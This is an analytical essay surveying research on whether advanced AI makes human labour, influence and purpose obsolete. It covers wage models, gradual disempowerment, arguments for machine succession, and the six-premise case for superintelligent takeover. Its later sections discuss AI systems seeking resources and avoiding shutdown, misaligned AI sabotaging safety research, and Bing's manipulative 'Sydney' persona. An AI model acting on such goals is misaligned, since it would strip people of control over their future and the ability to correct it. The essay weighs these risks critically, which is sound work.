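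In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes becoming world champion with only two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. Of the 136 games in that final, 119 were draws, and one player had 13 of the 17 losses. Edwards could still form plans that the engines of the time could not find. In one game he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn. The rest of the plan would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw, so he tried something else and the game was still drawn.

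The large number of draws doesn't prove that the human players added nothing. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect teams will draw whoever chooses the moves. A match between engines alone and the same engines with expert help would better show whether people contribute.

Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that as the machine improves, its human partner has fewer chances to correct a bad move but just as many to spoil a good one. They think people may still add value by setting objectives or handling exceptions. Shoresh is more hopeful that people can help choose the moves themselves. He simulated teams of a strong engine and a program that imitates human players, and found high potential for synergy. But a team has to know when to listen to its weaker member to benefit, and this probably gets harder as the gap between the two grows.

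### Experiments on human-AI teams

Experiments on ordinary tasks have had similar results. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A standard deviation is a unit based on how widely individual results vary.

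The teams' results depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the teams beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the teams fell 0.54 short of it. One research group ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was about equally accurate on each. At identifying birds, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 55 and the team 69. The team therefore did 14 points better than people alone (augmentation) but 4 points worse than the AI alone (negative synergy). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

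Most of those experiments tested older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams of people and AI did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work. The change from −0.23 in the earlier review to −0.35 is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that human help is becoming less useful.

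Neither review shows that people are obsolete, which would require showing that they can't help under any arrangement. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is a poor arrangement when the AI is the better judge. The same people might have helped if they had handled only the parts they did best. The 2026 review found better results where people and AI divided the work, though it can't show that the division caused them. Still, putting people in charge of a stronger AI has often made the results worse, which counts against the expectation that supervision will be the job left for people.

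### What an hour of human work is worth

Someone who is worse than an AI at everything may still find paid work, because the AI's time has other uses. A head chef who peels potatoes faster than anyone else in the kitchen still hires someone to peel them. Economists call this comparative advantage. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the extreme case of an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Some argue that even such an AI might gain from trading with people, since an hour it spends on one job can't go to another.

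Suppose an AI does in one hour what takes a person 100 hours, and an hour of its time costs $5. An hour of the person's work is then worth at most 5 cents, because the AI can do the same work for that price. If computing becomes so scarce that other customers will pay $5,000 for an hour of the AI's time, the person's hour is worth up to $50, even though neither the person nor the AI has changed. People can also earn more at tasks where the AI's lead is smaller. If an hour of the AI's time replaces only two human hours of calming frightened children, a person can earn up to $2.50 an hour when the AI costs $5 an hour, and up to $2,500 when it costs $5,000.

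Comparative advantage ensures that people have something to trade, but it sets no minimum on what they get for it. Matthew Barnett makes this point in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, and adds that anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage.

AI labour is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. If it keeps falling fourfold a year, the $5,000 hour would cost about $5 after five years, and the most a person could earn at the first task would fall from $50 to about 5 cents. Prices for reaching a given test score have fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year in the studies they cite, though competition between suppliers explains part of that. The trend may not extend to the most useful work, because more advanced systems may need much more computing. In fields such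 as computer security, attackers and defenders may also buy far more computing as its price falls.

Whether a worker could live on 5 cents an hour depends largely on what 5 cents will buy. Suppose every task in the economy comes to need a quarter as much computing. An hour of human work then saves a quarter as much computing as before, but each unit of computing produces four times as many goods. The two effects cancel, and the worker can buy as much as before. Workers lose out if the tasks they can do get cheaper faster than the things they need. Food and housing require land, and better algorithms can't create more of it, so wage forecasts depend heavily on what else is scarce.

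### When computing is the scarce input

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. The paper defines AGI as knowing how to do all economically valuable work by computer, including physical work through machines, which is more demanding than matching a typical person. Restrepo calls work such as producing food and energy "bottleneck" work, because the economy can't keep growing unless it grows too. Other work, perhaps hospitality or design, is "supplementary" and can stay at a fixed level. If AI did only part of the bottleneck work, the part left to people would hold back everything else. AI therefore ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage.

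If all work is bottleneck work, total output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing. Workers earn A times the computing needed to replace them. Suppose that Q and H both equal 1, so labour receives half of all income. If Q grows to 99, output becomes 50 times as large, wages stay exactly the same, and labour's share falls to 1 percent. It approaches zero as Q keeps growing. Restrepo's title comes from this result. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the world of the model hardly anyone would miss them.

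In this model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers have to pay them at least that much. This result depends heavily on the assumption about scarcity. If the workers in the zone also need land or minerals, they have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of these resources, which is plausible for energy but less so for land. The result also covers only total wages, so a particular group's pay can still drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only that group could do.

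### When people run out of harder tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assumes that the maximum difficulty machines can handle grows exponentially. If there is no limit to the complexity of human tasks, and enough very hard ones remain, people always have work that machines can't do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse.

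On the way to full automation, wages first rise, because the economy gets richer while human labour is still scarce. They can start to fall well before machines can do everything, if automation outpaces the building of new capital, such as factories and equipment. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within five. The simulated economy grew about ten times as fast as usual, but wages collapsed as full automation approached. In another simulation, a burst of automation left many hard tasks to people. Wages collapsed at first but recovered as capital caught up.

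The economist Philip Trammell, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that theory can't determine how low wages would settle once machines are perfect substitutes for people. Korinek and Suh get a low level by holding one parameter fixed while another changes, and Trammell reports that Korinek confirmed there is no particular justification for this. This is a serious criticism of how far they predict wages would fall, but wages could still fall.

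Trammell also shows how this could happen without any shortage of land. Suppose that owners can use their capital either alone, as robots (K₁), or as tools for human workers (K₂). In a simple version, output is

Y = A × K₁ + √(K₂ × B × L)

where L is the amount of labour, A is the productivity of the robots and B is the productivity of the workers. Owners shift capital between the two uses until both earn the same return, which gives a wage of B/(4A). Each time the robots become twice as productive, wages halve, even though total output rises. Steel that would have gone into tractors goes into robots, and farmers have to manage with fewer tools. Wages hold steady only if the workers' productivity grows as fast as the robots' does.

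### When land is the scarce input

Barnett's argument for Epoch AI relies on inputs that investment can't increase. Take a standard formula for output,

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

where A is now the general level of technology, L includes AI workers as well as people, K is capital and W is land. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by n^(−c). With c = 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages, and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter.

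Better technology can make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett's long-run pessimism therefore also depends on innovation running out. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which hardly seems physically possible. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. But AI workers need energy rather than food, and could keep working for less than a person needs to stay alive.

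Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance that they will within a century. His argument supports the longer forecast better. Trammell notes that only a small share of output currently pays for natural resources, so their scarcity probably does little to lower wages for now. A crash within 20 years would probably require the AI workforce to grow much faster than railways, factories and other capital, but Barnett says that AI could speed up their construction.

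Low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect living standards to rise sharply even as wages collapse, because people can also live on income from investments. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in an optimistic forecast. Whether everyone would share in the investment income depends partly on who holds political power.

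### Work kept for people

People sometimes want a human to do the work even when a machine could do it better. Chess engines can beat every grandmaster, yet audiences still watch grandmasters play. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects many jobs to move into a "relational sector", where the human who provides a good or service is part of its value. He compares this to the shift that moved 40 percent of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices.

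Experiments described in Fortune (2026) offer some support. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good after learning that a random group of others couldn't buy it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, this premium was much smaller when AI had helped to make the product, because people saw AI-made goods as easy to reproduce. Human involvement seems to make things feel scarce, but the experiments don't show how much people would spend on human services if machines offered better ones for almost nothing. Patel, who interviewed Imas, questioned whether people serving one another could ever be a large part of the economy.

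Restrepo doubts that the "human touch" is irreplaceable. Few parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. This argument is convincing when people want a result, such as a healthy child, but much less so for a football match or a visit from a friend, where they want a human to take part. No amount of computing could replace that work, so the model's limit on wages wouldn't apply to it.

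Law can also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps for humans "nostalgic jobs", and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing even when full automation is possible. Slowing automation can have a similar effect, but society gives up a growing share of the output it could have had. Trust may protect some jobs too, since many people will want to hold a person responsible when a decision goes wrong.

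A person in a protected job may still contribute nothing useful. If an AI writes better rulings than a judge does, the experiments on teams suggest that the judge's corrections could make those rulings worse. A judge who signs every draft without reading it is still paid, but is obsolete as Genewein and colleagues define the term. They also expect work that still requires people to become a bottleneck, which adds to the pressure to automate it.

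### What labour figures can show

Current figures on jobs and pay can't show how full automation would affect work, because today's tools still need a lot of human help. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise during the early stages of automation whether or not they later collapse, so rising wages today would be compatible with either outcome.

A fall in labour's share of income would look more like Restrepo's prediction, but it wouldn't determine what happens to wages. Trammell points out that in almost any economic model, full automation would greatly increase output and greatly reduce workers' share of it. Total wages are output multiplied by that share, so they could rise or fall. Labour's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and in the United States it was declining long before generative AI.

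Figures on how many businesses use AI are a better guide to how long a transition might take than to whether human work would still matter. Adoption takes time partly because people have to learn the tools and reorganise their work around them. A system that could take over whole jobs would probably require less learning and reorganising, so it might spread faster.

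## Whether humans would still have influence and purpose

People who no longer earn wages could still vote, own shares, argue about politics and decide how to spend their days. Becoming useless at work therefore wouldn't necessarily end their influence over society, though they could keep that influence and still see no point in anything they do. Some people also dispute whether humans should keep their position, because they think machines could rightly succeed them.

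### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system trying to take it. They observe that economies, states and cultures do roughly what people want, partly because of deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But much of this influence exists because institutions can't function without people, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen institutions that can.

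A state needs workers to tax and soldiers to defend it, which gives it a reason to run schools and to avoid enraging its soldiers' families. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture also depends on people, because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined everyone who adopted it tended to disappear along with them, though this limit was very loose and didn't prevent genocides.

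Cheap general AI could remove all of these needs. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, the state can tax their owners and has less reason to educate anyone. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders out of sympathy. Strikes have no force if companies can immediately replace the strikers with AI. AI systems could also write, spread and act on an ideology that was bad for every human.

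Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools for making and sharing their art but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic necessities or freedoms, even though the economy is booming.

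### Competition and feedback

People might hand over decisions to AI because those who do so do better than those who don't. Suppose two groups of companies start at equal size. One keeps people in charge and grows 5 percent a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows 10 percent. After 20 years the cautious companies have about 28 percent of the combined business, and after 50 years about 9 percent, although no company has changed its policy. The growth rates are invented, but human control can decline in this way even if many people refuse to give it up. States face the same pressure from military rivals.

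Expectations can speed this up. A student who thinks AI will soon do a surgeon's job has little reason to spend a decade training for it, and with fewer human surgeons, hospitals will need the AI more. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests the process could begin before AI replaces anyone. People will probably first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from what people want while people are still doing some of it.

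Changes in one institution also affect the others. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to win favourable laws, which then bring them more profit. Remedies may also cause problems. If the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. According to *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar spiral, in which people delegate because they are inefficient, lose their skills as a result, and become less and less able to resist.

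*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the trouble starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to run the economy and the state. The paper says recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014, which is weak support for such a broad claim. Kulveit and colleagues give a smaller but more concrete example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but it is an example of culture spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily.

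### The intelligence curse and Norway

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the political part of this problem "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals often do worse at raising ordinary people's living standards. One explanation is that a government living on oil revenue gains little from a productive population, so it neglects schools, courts and roads. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that live on AI revenue to have the same incentive. They think it will be stronger, because oil eventually runs out and someone still has to pump it.

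Norway is the obvious test, because oil provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, yet Norwegians are among the richest and healthiest people in the world. The state has saved over $1.7 trillion for them, more than $300,000 each. Drago and Laine accept the example but doubt that many countries could copy it, because Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil. Their caution is reasonable for autocracies, but today's rich democracies would also start with working institutions. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

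Norway is a limited test, however, because its government still taxes wages, employs human officials and drafts young people into the army. It shows that a state can get a large share of its money from a resource without neglecting its people, but not what happens when a state doesn't need people at all.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies, had similar resource income per person, about $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. An AI-run security service could remove that threat, and with it this reason to spend on welfare.

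*Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, overstates the resource curse. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The economist Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, rejects a different part of the theory, that oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing, because the experience of Norway, Australia, Chile and the United States doesn't support it. But *Position* makes a good point that if governments may later lose their reason to share AI revenue, it is better to pass the tax while they still have one.

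### Votes, property and loyal machines

Votes and property rights don't legally depend on having a job. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them and nobody confiscates their houses. This is a strong objection to the idea that people without economic value automatically lose their rights, but it isn't decisive, because retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves and whom the state needs. Kulveit and colleagues also worry less that governments will abolish elections than that elections will have little effect, because AI systems will advise the politicians, draft the laws and interpret them.

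Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the reply to Thorstad on the singularity, develops the objection about property in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. When human wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest the money for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies would push those wages down to the cost of running the copies, or governments could tax the wages. Davidson expects wealth to become extremely concentrated, but in human hands. He also thinks people with money would keep shaping culture, because AI systems would have to produce what those people want to buy.

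There are good replies to both points. Property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and people who lose their savings today can usually go back to work, which they might not be able to do after superintelligence. England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Culture shapes what people want, so a machine that produces most of it may also create the demand for it.

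In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit complains that such objections keep shifting the problem to another part of society. When he says that people will lose economic power, critics answer that the state will redistribute. When he says that the state will stop needing people, they appeal to democratic culture, and when he raises culture, they suggest an economic or political remedy. Kulveit is right that one cause could weaken all three at once, but the three could also strengthen one another. A democratic state that starts out serving its citizens can protect their income, which helps them defend democracy. The argument needs a reason why the harmful feedback would be stronger, and competition is a plausible reason, but not a certain one.

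Davidson's most important objection is that if developers solve misalignment (a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or humanity want), the few dozen people who run the leading countries and companies will have truthful, superhuman advisers to warn them before they lose control. These leaders are few enough to make a deal. Davidson guesses that aligned AI leaving every human powerless is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of fast AI researchers would be working on the problem for years. They would either fix it or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is a more familiar danger.

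Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI is aligned with. He argues that powerful companies and governments will build the most capable systems, and that those systems will serve the organisation rather than the public or even its nominal head. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has no say over how the government spends it. The example also supports the other side, though. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, so English kings didn't lose their power through a gradual change that nobody noticed.

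Davidson seems right that rule by a small group is more likely than everyone losing power, though the two outcomes may differ little for the eight billion people outside that group.

### Whether people would push back

A gradual process gives people time to react, and perhaps no single step is irreversible. A city that lets AI run its benefits office can hire officials again next year. Davidson therefore thinks that much of the work on this problem can wait until people can see how it develops and have better AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the process would also erode people's means of correcting mistakes. After twenty years, the city may have no experienced officials left to hire. Limits on AI also cost money, so companies will try to get around them, and a country that limits AI on its own may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible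 plan for stopping the process.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues from a sociological perspective that these scenarios leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, so society slides toward disaster with hardly any organised opposition. But just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, the expectation of powerful AI could produce mass movements, bans or violence well before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". It makes a smooth decline less likely but doesn't necessarily lead to a good outcome, since a movement may fail and a frightened government may use AI to suppress it.

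There are already signs of the public attention that Jedlička expects. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) introduced gradual disempowerment to a mass audience, and one researcher in it called the problem "a civilization-scale problem". However, this attention is still far from effective resistance.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes another criticism, that the argument assumes institutions serve people well enough today for corrective feedback to work. If they don't, proposals to preserve the current arrangement may preserve very little. Kulveit and colleagues say they aren't claiming today's institutions are just, and a flawed government can still get worse. But the criticism makes it harder to tell whether people are losing influence now or had already lost it.

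### When lost influence would be a catastrophe

Losing political influence in this way doesn't require superintelligence. AI that does most jobs, including police work and manual labour, about as well as a typical person would be enough if it were much cheaper. Making the loss permanent might take more capable AI, because a government would have to detect and defeat every future attempt to reverse it.

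Permanence matters because an existential catastrophe means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts survivors as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way ever to regain it. A century of rule by AI-equipped oligarchs would be terrible, but it would not be permanent disempowerment if their subjects eventually overthrew them.

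People also disagree about whether relative disempowerment would be a loss. Kulveit and colleagues say it would waste enormous human potential even if nobody's life got worse. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humans lose much of their share of wealth and decision-making but keep their rights and live alongside AI without violence. A small share of a vastly richer civilisation could still buy everyone a good life, but it would not let humans decide what that civilisation did, and they would depend on the continued goodwill of more powerful beings. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on how much one values self-government compared with welfare.

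### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Suppose people avoid all this, keep control and share the wealth. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what they would then live for. Scott Alexander explains in *Book Review* that most earlier utopias were "shallow", meaning they still had scarcity and sickness but handled them better. Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology has dealt with nearly every problem and human effort serves no practical purpose.

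People without jobs can still do useful things. A retired teacher, for example, may cook, exercise and help the grandchildren with their homework. Hammerton's *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a further stage, a "post-instrumental" society, in which AI could do almost any of these things better, including the things people do to improve themselves. A drug might provide the benefits of exercise, and an AI tutor might teach the grandchildren more in less time. The teacher could still exercise and help with homework, but no longer because it was useful.

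For a world without paid work, Bostrom recommends a culture that prepares people for leisure. This seems manageable, because many people already find more meaning in their families, hobbies and religion than in their jobs. The post-instrumental world is a harder problem, and one answer Bostrom considers is for people to give themselves artificial purposes, which are goals that only their own effort can achieve. Someone who wants to climb a mountain can't delegate it, because taking a helicopter to the top wouldn't count as climbing. Other goals depend on particular people. For example, a woman who wants her brother at her wedding won't accept a robot in his place, even if the robot is more charming.

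Such goals can be absorbing, but they may not fully replace the knowledge that someone needs what you do. Cooking because your child is hungry is different from cooking because the family has agreed to pretend that the kitchen robot is broken. Bostrom also expects human nature to become malleable, so that people could alter themselves to feel fulfilled. That would remove the distress, but it probably wouldn't settle whether they still had a purpose. A drug that made counting blades of grass feel deeply meaningful would not change the activity itself.

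A reviewer quoted in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, complains that after a long build-up Bostrom leaves the main question unanswered, with "an abrupt oops, out of time on page 427". The reviewer wanted specific predictions rather than a survey of possible answers. The complaint about the book is fair, but predicting how people will behave cannot establish what would make their lives worthwhile, and different people may well need different answers.

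Cheap general AI would be enough to end the need for paid work, but only something close to superintelligence could make nearly all other effort unnecessary too. Neither change would be an existential catastrophe by itself, because people who are alive, free and bored can still decide to change how they live, and could even keep some tasks for themselves. Hammerton's review usefully calls the danger "existentialist" rather than existential.

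### The case for machine successors

Some people think humans should not try to keep their place. The best-known researcher among them is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton suggests seeing AI as an "inevitable next big step" for the universe, which people should welcome with courage and pride. He also argues, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He thinks they may eventually become our successors, and proposes that people not resist.

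Daniel Faggella sets a stricter standard for what should succeed humans. In the podcast episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, part of a series in which Sutton was a guest, he asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor". On that view, which machines come next matters a great deal. On October 5, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity, though he didn't say in the post what would happen to the people.

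The most serious argument for succession is that a being's moral value doesn't depend on what it is made of. If digital minds can be happy, it seems arbitrary to care only about biological ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if the welfare of AI agents counts for nothing, whatever they consume is "counterfeit utility", a waste of resources that people could have used. If their welfare does count, even the complete collapse of human consumption could be acceptable, as long as the AI civilisation is well enough off. If each AI mind mattered only a thousandth as much as a person, ten trillion of them would match the moral weight of ten billion people, and copying makes such numbers conceivable.

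Sutton's claim that succession by AI is inevitable adds little to the case for accepting it. If he is right, resisting succession is pointless but not wrong, and if people can still prevent it, they need a reason to let it happen.

### The case against succession

The calculation fails if AI systems have no experiences. In 2014, Bostrom warned of a civilisation with technological marvels but nobody left to enjoy them, a "Disneyland with no children". Superior intelligence would not rule this out, because we can't tell whether a system feels anything from its ability to prove theorems. The argument for succession therefore needs evidence about consciousness and welfare, not ability. It doesn't strictly require superintelligence either, since a vast population of happy digital minds at human level would raise the same question.

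Even if AI systems are conscious, people may be entitled to prefer their own survival. *Alignment and succession* quotes this defence of that view: "You're allowed to have goals just because you have them". Parents, for example, don't have to show that their children are objectively better than other people's before feeding them. A commenter replies that after fifty years of living with AI, people might come to regard it as their descendant, and asks why someone who expects to think this later shouldn't accept it now. One good reason is that they might be wrong, and waiting lets them find out before doing anything irreversible.

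*A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* argues that people who reject any special loyalty to humans should still favour them if they care impartially about the growth of intelligence, because evolution made humans into self-improving beings. A machine that redesigned itself would also be self-improving, which seems to weaken the argument.

Humans could also give AI authority without being replaced. Forethought, a research organisation, asks whether the best future would hand important moral decisions to AI. It considers the risks that the AI might be misaligned, that a few people might use the handover to seize power, and that the AI might lock in whatever values it had at the time. Letting people keep some of the decisions might avoid part of this risk. Davidson goes further and says it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI, because humans are often selfish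 and incompetent. But if people can't take back the power they hand over, the outcome depends on whether they judged the AI correctly.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres raises the problem of consent in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (October 2026), which attacks both replacing humans outright and the plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which people willingly hand all power to virtuous superintelligences. Torres says that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose such a handover, and that its supporters haven't thought about how the transition would go. The figure is rhetoric rather than a measurement, but the supporters do seem to be a very small minority. Torres suggests that the attempt might lead to war, but offers this as a hypothesis, not a recommendation, and endorses only debate and persuasion. The hypothesis is similar to Jedlička's prediction that people would react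 before the machines were ready to take over.

Torres also quotes Scott Alexander, who wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". On this view, never building superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach its potential. That is an argument against a permanent ban, but it doesn't support replacing anyone. A delay of several decades would leave the choice open. Replacement that ended in human extinction would be an existential catastrophe by definition, however well the successors lived. People who favour succession can reply that such an extinction might still be good for the universe, but they would be choosing for everyone who disagreed.

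## The argument that superintelligence threatens human survival

An existential catastrophe means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a war that killed half of all people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative ones, which build up through many smaller harms. Humanity's gradual loss of influence would be accumulative. The best-known argument about superintelligence is about a decisive catastrophe, and it doesn't assume that the machine would hate humans.

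### The argument in six premises

1. People will build superintelligence.
2. It will pursue goals.
3. Its goals will differ from ours.
4. Such goals will give it reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down, at humanity's expense.
5. It will have the power to prevail.
6. Humanity will then go extinct or permanently lose control of its future.

If all six premises are true, superintelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung defends a similar chain of premises and concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Most people who worry about superintelligence claim only that each premise is likely enough to make the conclusion a serious risk.

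Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the most forceful case. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for more than two decades. MIRI's shorter statement, *The Problem*, says the institute's research leaders would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response. They want a worldwide halt, possibly lasting generations.

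Whether people will build superintelligence depends on the pace of progress, and whether it could prevail over humans depends on how much power intelligence brings. The rest of the argument is about what such a system would try to do.

### Goals and tools

MIRI defines a system as pursuing a goal, based on its behaviour, if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. For example, the chess program Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent, and it immediately finds another plan when its current one is blocked. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, complicated projects must behave like this, because such projects keep running into obstacles.

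One objection is that developers could build a superintelligence that isn't an agent. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler proposed dividing advanced AI into many services, each with a limited task. One might design a chip and another test it, and neither would have plans beyond its task. But customers will pay more for a system that does the whole job, and companies already sell agents that work for hours or days without help. Even if careful developers stuck to limited services, others probably wouldn't.

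This makes it likely that superintelligent systems would have goals, but the argument also requires those goals to be broad. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales contrasts two trading systems. One has to advise on a single trade within the next minute. The other has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods. Only the unlimited goal gives a system much reason to care who runs civilisation. Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals. Commercial demand favours longer tasks, but even a year-long task has a time limit.

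### Any intelligence with any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, named in a 2012 paper, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Bostrom's examples of possible goals include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible.

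In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do and more. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and give up bad ones, so a being with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program. People who fear superintelligence expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

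In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese without believing it. It could also consider whether to change its goal, but it would need a standard for comparing goals, and its current goal supplies one. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will judge the switch by whether it leads to more paperclips. Häggström allows for exceptions in which switching would produce more paperclips. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser switches to protecting ecosystems, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

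Häggström shows that the argument can use a single sense of intelligence throughout, but this reply assumes a system with one clear goal. Systems trained on human writing may instead have many conflicting tendencies, and reflection could change what they do, for better or worse. Häggström also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that would change a superintelligence's goals. Even if there are, humans might not survive. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they add that extinction might not require harming anyone.

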